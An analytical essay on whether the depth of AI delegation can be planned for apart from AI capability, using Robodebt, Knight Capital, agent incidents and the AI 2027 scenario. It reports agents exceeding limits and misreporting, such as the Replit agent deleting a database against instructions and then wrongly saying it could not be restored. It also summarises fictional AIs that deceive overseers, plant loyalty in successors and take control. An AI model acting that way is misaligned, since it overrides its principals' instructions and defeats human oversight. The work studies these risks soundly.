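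Other studies have found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with people at the West Point military academy and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias, or excessive reliance on a machine's output, in nine studies but not in four others, all of which had experts doing tasks like those in their real jobs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's report from the notes of doctors who didn't.

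Deference to AI is not inevitable, and it probably depends on how much work it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A clerk approving her two-hundredth payment of the day has much less reason to think for herself than a specialist who sees one patient at a time.

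*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people who supervise agents receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard it as a core weakness of human approval. Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it deliberately, or to give reviewers harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. A reviewer in that position still formally approves each action, but the agent or, worse, the attacker effectively makes the decision.

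### Skills that fade

Reviewers can also lose the ability to check an agent's work. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programming skill helped participants find hidden defects. If reviewers' skills decline after an agent takes over the work, they will miss more of its mistakes and be less able to do the job themselves.

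Some of the best evidence from real work comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, it is worrying because the doctors were still doing colonoscopies regularly.

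Staff who no longer do the job may leave. Suppose a benefits office with 100 officers hands its rulings to an agent, then loses 15 per cent of its remaining officers each year without replacing them. If running the service by hand would take 60 officers, the office will have too few after a little over three years. If those who remain also become 10 per cent slower each year, it will lose the capacity to run the service by hand in less than two years.

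Recruiting new officers may not help quickly, because experienced ones have to train them. The World Economic Forum article on the autonomy paradox similarly argues that if junior employees at companies no longer do the work that develops their judgement, nobody will have that judgement five years later. An office can slow the loss by having officers decide some claims each week without the agent. But this costs money and shows no benefit until something goes wrong, so it is an obvious thing to cut when budgets are tight.

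The function then reaches level 4, although nobody decided that it should. Managers who want to remove a bad agent can do so only by ending the service.

### Simple systems with great authority

Software far less capable than a modern agent has already held this kind of authority. The table compares three cases.

| | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Knight Capital, United States |
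|---|---|---|---|
| What the system could do | Average a year's income and compare it with what people had reported | Score benefit claims for the risk of error or fraud | Split customers' orders and send them to exchanges |
| Authority | Raise debts without human review | Select claims for investigation | Trade with the firm's money, with no effective overall limit |
| Who could stop it | Ministers, officials or a court | Ministers, officials or a court | The firm's own staff |
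| Time taken | More than four years | About six years | About 45 minutes |

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had received too much in benefits. Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, says the scheme ran from a pilot in early 2015 to late 2019. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* explains that the software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

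This goes wrong for anyone with uneven earnings. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 every time. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (an invented rule), the software calculates a debt of

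13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850

She owes nothing but now has to prove it, perhaps with payslips several years old. According to the Royal Commission's report, quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the scheme's online phase. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued some 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million.

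At least some of this harm came from the rule rather than from delegation, because the averaging would have been just as unlawful if officials had done it by hand. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, of which only two are specifically about automated decisions, while 13 concern government lawyers and their advice. A more capable AI that faithfully applied the same rule would have produced the same false debts.

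Bad policy made the debts false, but giving software the authority to apply it greatly increased the number of people it could reach. According to figures widely reported in early 2017, the department went from about 20,000 of these interventions a year to 20,000 a week. At the old rate, the scheme's roughly 1.15 million reviews would have taken 57 years. Automation also removed officials who might have telephoned an employer and found that the student had stopped working.

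In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax administration used a model from 2013 onward to score benefit applications by risk. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials investigated the applications with the highest scores, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model didn't show them why a score was high, so they had no particular fact to check.

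Much of the harm after that came from the law. Under the prevailing interpretation, a parent who had made a small error could lose the whole year's benefit. Someone who received €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of her own share of the childcare costs might have to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Officials also accused hundreds of families at a single childcare agency of fraud without using a model to select them.

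Tens of thousands of families suffered in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Under a fair law, being wrongly suspected would have inconvenienced families without ruining them. The model made people without Dutch nationality more likely to be suspected. It had less formal authority than Robodebt's software, because officials still made the decisions.

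Almost all the harm in the Knight Capital case came from delegation. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, a technician at the American trading firm forgot to copy new code to one of eight servers. On 1 August 2012, an instruction meant for the new code activated an old function on that server, which kept sending orders without tracking whether earlier ones had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million.

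The staff had the authority to stop the software but didn't know what was wrong with it. An internal system had sent 97 emails about an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. When the staff did respond, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers fail in the same way. A human trader who misread an instruction could also have lost a lot of money, but could not have made 1,500 trades a second. A limit on the firm's total position would have prevented most of the loss.

 

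All three systems followed fixed procedures or simple statistics. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Royal Commission found Robodebt's system "extremely rigid" and unable to go beyond a set of defined actions. An AI agent has more discretion, so it might notice that the student had lost her job, but it might also do something nobody had thought to forbid.

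### Agent failures in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

Amazon had a similar problem that December. According to the *Financial Times*, engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes to a live system, and it deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in. One service used by customers was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, saying an engineer had broader permissions than expected. If Amazon is right, the agent had too much authority, and an equally capable Kiro with narrower permissions would not have caused the outage.

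Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had a smaller accident in February 2026. She asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval, but it began deleting them without waiting. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer. She thought her inbox was so large that the agent had lost her instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation. The agent was supposed to operate at level 1, but it operated at level 3 for the few minutes it took her to reach the computer.

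These incidents are well documented partly because the people harmed were able to publicise them. They don't show how often agents fail. A benefits agent that wrongly refused one claim in thirty would not attract similar publicity, because each claimant would see only her own refusal letter.

### Does this future correct itself?

One objection is that a future full of bad agents can't last, because people withdraw authority from agents that fail visibly. Replit responded to Lemkin's case by separating its customers' test databases from their live ones. Amazon began requiring a second person to review access to live systems. California removed Waymo's cars from its freeways within a week of the incidents there.

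Weak agents may also keep their reviewers attentive. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters algorithmic recommendations of varying quality on nearly 8,000 CVs. Recruiters with the better algorithm put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately. If people generally behave this way, a mediocre agent is safer than you would expect from its error rate, because its reviewers don't trust it.

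But alertness after a failure may not last. Dissanayake and colleagues also gave their participants tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed its checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 that came after an intervening task with correct code. This comparison rests on very few people, and participants overall did no better after a visible failure than before one.

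The reviewers did improve after seeing the results of their first three tasks, fixing 51 per cent of hidden defects, up from 28 per cent. Practice may account for some of the improvement, but the result still suggests that reviewers need to learn which of their past approvals were wrong. A benefits officer usually finds this out only if a claimant appeals.

Robodebt is a much harder case for the objection, because its failures were highly visible. The Royal Commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that the government then chose "to double down". The same document reports 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 in the later phases, so about 81 per cent came after the problem was apparent.

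The usual checks also failed to stop Robodebt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite several inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, quotes the commissioner's dismay that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other bodies had not presented "any hindrance". The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, and the scheme ended in mid-2020 because of a court ruling.

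Robodebt differed from the Replit and Amazon cases in who bore the losses. Lemkin lost his own data and could take his business elsewhere. The people who received false debts couldn't choose another benefits agency, while the ministers who could have stopped the scheme expected it to save money. It has since cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, but those costs came too late to influence the decision. A court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, and some payments won't begin until mid-2028, 13 years after the pilot.

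Since November 2025, a rules-based algorithm in Australia has decided how much government-funded home care an older person receives. A trained assessor collects the information but cannot change the result, even if she thinks it is clinically wrong. Liao reports on an aged-care website that early official guidance promised an override, but that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing removed it before launch. Here too, software is only part of the cause. The law requires officials to classify people by a prescribed method, according to the department's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026).

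The correction has been quicker this time, though incomplete. Against the government's wishes, the Senate passed a bill for a human override in July 2026. That morning, the minister had promised a way to refer difficult cases to the head of the department, according to Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026). *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a review route for exceptional circumstances is expected to start in January 2027, 14 months after the algorithm came into use. The Ombudsman found in October that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt recommendations, including one for a body to audit automated decisions. He did not test how often the algorithm was wrong. The department argues that a standard method shares out limited funds more fairly.

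Self-correction is therefore most likely where the person who grants the authority also suffers from the mistakes, as a shopkeeper does when her agent orders the wrong stock. It is least likely in functions like benefits, where the losses fall on people with little power to object. Delay can also make correction impossible. After about three years, the benefits office that loses 15 per cent of its officers a year has too few left to work by hand. If its managers took as long as the Australian government did to abandon a bad system, only about half the officers would remain.

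This future could end because the technology improves, before people withdraw any authority. The ICO expects suppliers to train more sophisticated models on the requests and mistakes of the early agents. A welfare ministry's agent might then become good at its job after several years of doing it badly. Claimants would receive better rulings, but the ministry would still be unable to do the work itself, which would put it in a difficult position in its next serious dispute with the supplier.

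## Does competition make deep delegation inevitable?

Competition may eventually leave people no choice about how much to delegate. If agents come to do most jobs better than people, a firm that pays a clerk to release each payment will lose customers to one that lets an agent do it, and an army that waits for an officer's approval will lose to one that doesn't. The organisations that survive will have delegated about as much as their agents can handle. A planner who knew how capable AI would be in 2035 could then work out how much authority it would have, allowing for a short delay, and would not need a separate axis for delegation.

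The main objection to treating delegation as a separate axis is that competition will make deep delegation inevitable. People who hold this view can accept that firms with the same model delegate very differently in 2026, and that hospitals may take years to reorganise. But they expect those differences to disappear as agents improve, because the competitive disadvantage of holding back will grow every year.

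### Why holding back can be costly

Suppose two wholesalers compete to supply the same restaurants and use the same agent to write quotes. The agent gets 2 per cent of quotes wrong, and each wrong quote costs the wholesaler $1,000 on average. A reviewer who costs $5 a quote catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, so each review prevents an average loss of $16, a net saving of $11, but takes an hour. If only one wholesaler reviews its quotes, some restaurants accept the other's faster offer, which shifts an average of $20 in profit per quote to the faster wholesaler from the slower one. The table shows each wholesaler's gain or loss per quote, compared with when both review.

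| | Rival reviews | Rival doesn't review |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler reviews | $0 | −$20 |
| Wholesaler doesn't review | +$9 | −$11 |

A wholesaler is $9 better off without the review, whatever its rival does, so both drop it and each ends up $11 worse off than if both had kept it. In the warship formula, the rival's speed raises *D*, the loss from delay, until the review does more harm than good.

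The pressure can also spread from firm to firm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites a prediction by Critch and Russell that fully automated companies will prefer to trade with each other because those deals go through faster. A wholesaler that kept its reviewer could then lose its suppliers as well as its customers. The paper also quotes a study of rivalry between states, which found that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

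But even under competition, capability alone doesn't determine how much people delegate. The wholesalers' agent gets one quote in fifty wrong, and they would both have done better to keep checking it. If restaurants waited until Friday to compare offers, an hour's delay wouldn't matter, and the wholesalers would review the same agent's quotes. A planner who knew only the agent's error rate could not predict whether the wholesalers would check its quotes. Capability would determine delegation only if competition were intense almost everywhere and nobody could agree on rules to restrain it.

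### A race in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes how a race could move authority to AI step by step. In it, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is racing its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 doing its research. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company and asks to stop using it until they know more. But the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

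Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 rather than to OpenBrain. OpenBrain gives Agent-5 increasing autonomy, hoping to win the race. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations, so most of their authority is only formal. Agent-5 then persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the commanders set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. By 2029 leaders only appear to lead, and everyone knows that people would lose a fight with the AIs.

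Each step in the story has a plausible motive, but competition explains less than it first seems to. OpenBrain could have waited before widening Agent-5's authority, because by then DeepCent has fallen three months behind and China's leader is offering unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders instead ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" Agent-5 also makes sure that evidence likely to alarm the committee never appears, so a more honest AI in the same race might have received less authority.

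Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a second ending to *AI 2027* that starts from the same committee vote, but in which OpenBrain slows down and humans remain in control. Both endings start with the same AI and diverge over whether to keep using it, a decision that two changed votes would have reversed. The vote is especially relevant to the choice of axes because it changes the depth of delegation while the AI's capability is the same.

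### The forecasters' later views

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have kept comparing their scenario with events. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, they estimated that real progress was about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. As far as they knew, the Chinese government had neither merged the country's AI projects nor made computing power a high priority, so that part of the race had not started.

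Lifland, Halstead and colleagues brought their forecasts forward in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all say that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A company at that point could still employ human researchers alongside AI.

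These forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can and that nobody deliberately slows them down. They predict what AI could do under those conditions, but not what people will permit.

The forecasters don't treat the race as inevitable either. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to the introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, but the two governments would keep the arrangement reversible. Delegation would therefore stop short of level 4 on the five-step scale, even though people would hand over most of their work.

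In December 2026, Lifland argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the best course was to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible "without losing to China". He thus accepts part of the objection, because under his fallback plan China's progress would set the minimum speed of research.

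### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the competition argument from firms and armies to whole societies. They argue that firms, ministries and individuals, just by following their own incentives, could cause people to permanently lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture, even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI plotting to take over.

The argument requires AI that eventually outcompetes people in almost every role, so it doesn't apply if agents never become more than moderately capable. An agent that mishandles one payment in fifty can do a great deal of damage, but people would still be worth employing, and institutions would still need them.

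Kulveit and colleagues' first premise is that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to run them. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also steer them without trying. Cafés, for example, sell the coffee people like because people have wages to spend on it. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. States have needed taxpayers, educated workers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

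Kulveit and colleagues' evidence includes rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. These states depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Norway is a counterexample, since it earns large sums from oil and remains a democracy. A defender of the premise could reply that Norway still needs its people for nearly everything else, and that its democracy is older than its oil industry. But if older institutions protected Norwegians, the effect of AI will also depend on the institutions each country has when it arrives, which is a reason to expect countries with the same AI to have different outcomes.

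### Can people stay competitive?

The second premise is that AI will become a more competitive substitute for people in almost every function, partly because it will make better decisions. A firm can also copy a good agent for the price of the computing, while every new accountant needs years of training. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for their human staff but face few equivalent costs for AI. If students expect agents to take over accounting, fewer will study it, leaving firms fewer human accountants to hire.

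Some customers will still prefer people, but this protects human jobs more than human authority. A human nurse can sit by a patient's bed while an agent chooses the treatment, and diners rarely know who picked a restaurant's suppliers. The preference protects authority only where customers can see who decides, such as when two firms in a dispute choose a human arbitrator. Customers also need money to act on their preferences. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most people earn it by working, so without a great deal of redistribution, a fall in wages would reduce demand for human service too.

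Liability can change the result even when firms compete fiercely. In the wholesalers' example, dropping the review saves $5 in wages and gains or protects $20 in profit, and it costs a wholesaler 1.6 per cent of the average loss from a mistake. The two sides balance when

0.02 × 0.8 × *L* = $5 + $20

which gives *L* = $1,562.50. If a court made wholesalers pay for restaurants' spoiled food and lost bookings, and this raised the average loss to $2,000, each wholesaler would keep its reviewer whatever its rival did. They would not need to reach any agreement or even trust each other.

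This protection weakens as agents improve. If the error rate fell to 0.2 per cent, the average loss would have to exceed $15,625 for the review to be worth keeping. Liability also does little to restrain a firm that can't pay. A company with $100,000 in assets has no more to lose from a $10 million mistake than from a $100,000 one. Liability law can therefore delay deep delegation and make it safer, but probably can't prevent it once agents are very reliable.

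Regulation that applies to every competitor can remove the disadvantage of holding back from delegation. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI's autonomy in some fields, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work. They expect such measures to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more money a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to get round it. A country that holds back may also become poorer than its rivals.

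That last problem matters much more for some functions than for others. A factory with strict rules may lose orders to a foreign one, but taxis in San Francisco don't compete with taxis abroad, and a benefits office has no competitors. A ministry can keep its human officers for decades if voters are willing to pay them. Even a stopgap matters to anyone planning for 2035 if it lasts ten years.

### Pressures that reinforce each other

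The third premise is that the economy, the state and culture can weaken one another's restraints, so people may not be able to rely on governments to restrain firms or on voters to restrain governments. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did with its own profits for decades.

Well-meant remedies can make matters worse too. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The payments replace lost wages, but citizens now depend on them, which gives the government leverage. Citizens also lose their economic leverage over the government, because it no longer depends on their taxes. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, the burden has shifted from the economy to the state.

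In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account always makes the problem worse, and that they pay little attention to people who organise against a change and reverse it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička also notes that many of the workers AI threatens are now highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

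Jedlička's examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. He himself says that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues could add that strikers have power only while their employer needs them. They also expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest, though Jedlička thinks they treat the possibility of conflict too briefly.

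The timing of resistance therefore matters. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people bring about before very advanced AI exists, because they expect it. People who act that early have leverage because employers and governments still need them, but they may have very little if they wait until agents can replace them. Jedlička doesn't estimate the chance of either outcome. He allows that events could follow the gradual story for years until unrest suddenly interrupted them.

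Some resistance has begun inside the AI industry. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a request by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies for the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. These tools would make it possible to slow down later; the employees did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". These people know the competitive pressure firsthand, and they evidently think coordination could reduce it.

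Governments would find it harder to coordinate on delegation than on building AI. In *AI 2027*, diplomats discussing a treaty note that large data centres are hard to hide. But satellites can't show whether a military officer still approves each target or whether a benefits officer reads the files, and a government could remove an approval step in seconds after inspectors left. A treaty could limit delegation indirectly by limiting how capable agents become, as in *AI 2040*, though if that worked, it would hold back capability more than delegation.

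### Influence that is hard to regain

The fourth premise is that people who lose influence over these systems will be unable to regain it. This permanence would make gradual disempowerment an existential catastrophe rather than a few decades of harm.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation, however extensive, doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment unless people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and permanently lost every realistic way to restore it. A society that has handed most decisions to agents may still be able to replace them, change their objectives or take back the right to decide. Even a long failure to recover doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Extensive delegation, the loss of influence and the permanence of that loss therefore each need separate evidence.

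This is a fair criticism of anyone who moves directly from "agents decide most things" to "humans have lost control forever". Kulveit and colleagues describe several mechanisms that could block recovery, including the loss of skills and economic leverage and a police force that no longer needs people, but they don't show that these would block every route permanently. In a simulation in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), institutions passed the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some safeguards. These timelines depend on the assumed rate at which human capacity declines.

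Scenario planners can use a much weaker version of the premise. A delegation can matter without being permanent, as long as reversing it costs more than making it did. Suppose a benefits office expects to save $2 million a year by letting an agent decide claims, so it delegates and its officers leave. Appeals and compensation then turn out to be so expensive that the agent costs $3 million a year more than the officers would have. Hiring and training new officers would cost $20 million, while keeping the agent would cost an extra $15 million over a five-year budget, so the office keeps the agent.

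A neighbouring office that never let its officers go would keep them, even with equally capable AI and the same prices. The first office is at level 4 and its neighbour may be at level 0, entirely because of their different histories. With these numbers, the first office would go back to using officers only if the agent cost at least $4 million a year more than they would.

Irreversible steps therefore weaken the link between capability and delegation. Delegation might not fall even if AI progress slowed or people discovered that agents were worse than they had thought. A planner who knew only how capable AI was in 2035 would not know which functions people could still take back.

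### When delegation makes AI more capable

Delegation can also increase capability, though the objection describes only the reverse effect. A company that lets agents do more of its AI research may develop better agents sooner. In *AI 2027*, this feedback loop produces most of the progress, and by June 2027 removing all the human researchers would slow OpenBrain's research by only half.

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which METR had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that it guessed "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration was due to AI. They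 calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, which puts this kind of acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

These figures describe one company and its progress on well-specified tasks, which may not extend to work that calls for judgement. The range is wide, and the share due to AI is a guess. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. METR measured how much AI helped, not how much authority it had. Engineers who review every line of an agent's code may still work much faster than they would without the agent.

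Even so, an acceleration of this size could turn a difference in delegation into a difference in capability. Suppose two companies start with the same model, and the first progresses 1.7 times as fast because it delegates more of its research to agents. After a year it is more than eight months ahead. An observer at that point might mistake the first company's better AI for the cause of its greater delegation, when it is mainly the result.

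Anthropic has begun a small experiment in breaking this loop. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable, even though the model can do the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because a company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. They are longer than the waits themselves, presumably because each new generation of AI has to wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly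 inadequate. The offer fits the objection fairly well, since a company in a race did hold back, but not by much.

This loop runs mainly through AI companies. A hospital that lets an agent pay its suppliers, or a ministry that lets one rule on claims, doesn't noticeably speed up AI research. Planners can therefore let delegation in AI companies affect capability and treat delegation elsewhere as a separate uncertainty.

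### How much independence an axis needs

Competition probably makes capability and delegation rise together, which weakens the case for treating them as independent, but it doesn't follow that one axis is enough. Suppose a planner thinks high and low capability are equally likely, and the same for deep and shallow delegation. If the two were independent, each of the four combinations would have a 25 per cent chance. With a correlation of 0.6, the two matching combinations would have a 40 per cent chance each, and the two mismatched ones 10 per cent each. A planner who inferred delegation from capability alone would then be wrong one time in five. The correlation would have to be about 0.9 for this to fall to one in twenty.

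The delay between capability and delegation could justify the axis even if competition eventually led firms to delegate deeply. The delay could be very long if deep delegation spread only as cautious firms lost business to rivals. Suppose firms that delegate deeply have 5 per cent of a market, and their sales grow 20 per cent faster each year than those of cautious firms. They would need about 16 years to reach half the market. Cautious firms can also copy their rivals, which would shorten the delay considerably, though firms that mainly copy others will also copy their caution. In the summer of 2026 many firms told VentureBeat that they expected to keep human approval.

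A short delay can also span a lot of AI progress. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. An organisation two years behind therefore gives its agents the authority that suited agents able to complete tasks only a hundredth as long. Faster progress puts more pressure on organisations to catch up, but it also widens the gap created by each year of delay.

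Differences between countries could last longer than differences between firms. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths because their laws, labour protections and political systems differ. Kulveit and colleagues describe an incentive that would also vary between countries. A ruler who fears disloyal officials may want to replace them with AI, because AI under the ruler's control wouldn't form its own power base. Such a ruler might accept a mediocre agent that a democracy with a trusted civil service would reject. A country that made the worse choice could eventually fall behind its competitors, slowly if the choice concerned a benefits office but possibly very quickly if it concerned an army at war.

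The objection's strength for a particular planner depends on when agents will outperform people across most jobs. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. If Erdil is right, agents will not outcompete people at everything by 2030, and competition will push organisations towards deep delegation in only some functions.

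If Kokotajlo is right, competition will have only a year or two before 2030 to push organizations to delegate deeply. That may be too short for most hospitals and benefits offices, but it might be long enough for AI companies and armed forces, especially if the AI is as persuasive as Agent-5 in AI 2027.

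## How to build scenarios with delegation as an axis

A planner should start with a single function, because competition pushes organisations towards deep delegation much harder in some functions than in others. In the invented example below, a health regulator oversees 200 independent hospitals and wants to know how they will order medicines in 2032. Each hospital places about 500 orders a day, and its managers decide how much of that work to give to AI agents.

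### Whose delegation should vary?

For the regulator, depth of delegation is an outside uncertainty because the hospitals decide it. For any one hospital, its own depth is a choice, so it belongs among the options the hospital tests and not in the scenarios. The hospital's scenarios can instead vary how much its suppliers and its bank delegate, since it can't control that.

Whether to treat delegation as a choice or an outside uncertainty depends on who the scenarios are for. A health ministry can require human approval by law, so it partly chooses how much other organisations delegate. Its scenarios should describe what hospitals would do without a new law. A small pharmacy can in principle choose any level of delegation, but it will probably accept the default settings of the software it buys. If its wholesaler stops taking telephone orders, it may need an agent to order anything. The pharmacy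 should therefore treat some of its own delegation as an outside uncertainty.

The regulator scores only the domain it is planning for. It can ignore military delegation, but it may want a separate score for banks, because a bank's fraud agent could block the hospitals' payments.

It also scores breadth and depth separately. If 180 of 200 hospitals use agents that need approval for every order, breadth is 90 per cent and depth is level 1 on the five-step scale. If only 20 hospitals use agents but can no longer order without them, breadth is 10 per cent and depth in those hospitals is level 4. A single adoption score would probably rank the 180 hospitals higher, although only the 20 would run out of medicines if the agents failed.

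### Nine combinations

The regulator measures capability by the share of orders an agent gets wrong in tests: one in ten (low), one in 50 (moderate) or one in 1,000 (high). Suppose a wrong order costs a hospital $1,000 on average, mostly for an urgent replacement. Reviewing an order costs $5 and catches 80 per cent of mistakes, so each review prevents an average loss of $80 if the agent's capability is low, $16 if it is moderate and 80 cents if it is high. A hospital that considered only these costs would review orders until it had a highly capable agent.

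Hospitals may do something else, so the table crosses the three capability levels with three depths.

| Depth | Low capability | Moderate capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 0–1: people place or approve orders | Can persist, because checking clearly pays. | Can persist, because checking still pays. | Can persist if a law or an insurer requires approval. |
| Levels 2–3: agents order unless stopped, or report afterwards | Transitional, because shortages soon lead hospitals to restore approval. | Transitional, because hospitals restore approval, get better agents or lose their buyers. | Can persist if human buyers stay in practice. |
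| Level 4: hospitals cannot take ordering back | Incoherent, because staff who keep correcting orders can also place them. | Can persist, because replacing the agent costs more than tolerating it. | Can persist, because few people see a reason to change. |

Whether a scenario can plausibly combine an unreliable agent with deep delegation depends on the function. If an agent gets one in ten of a hospital's 500 daily orders wrong, it makes 50 mistakes a day, and wards notice missing medicines. The hospital has to keep staff who know how to order so that they can correct the mistakes, which stops it from reaching level 4. A benefits office could reach level 4 with an equally unreliable agent, because claimants who are wrongly refused may give up.

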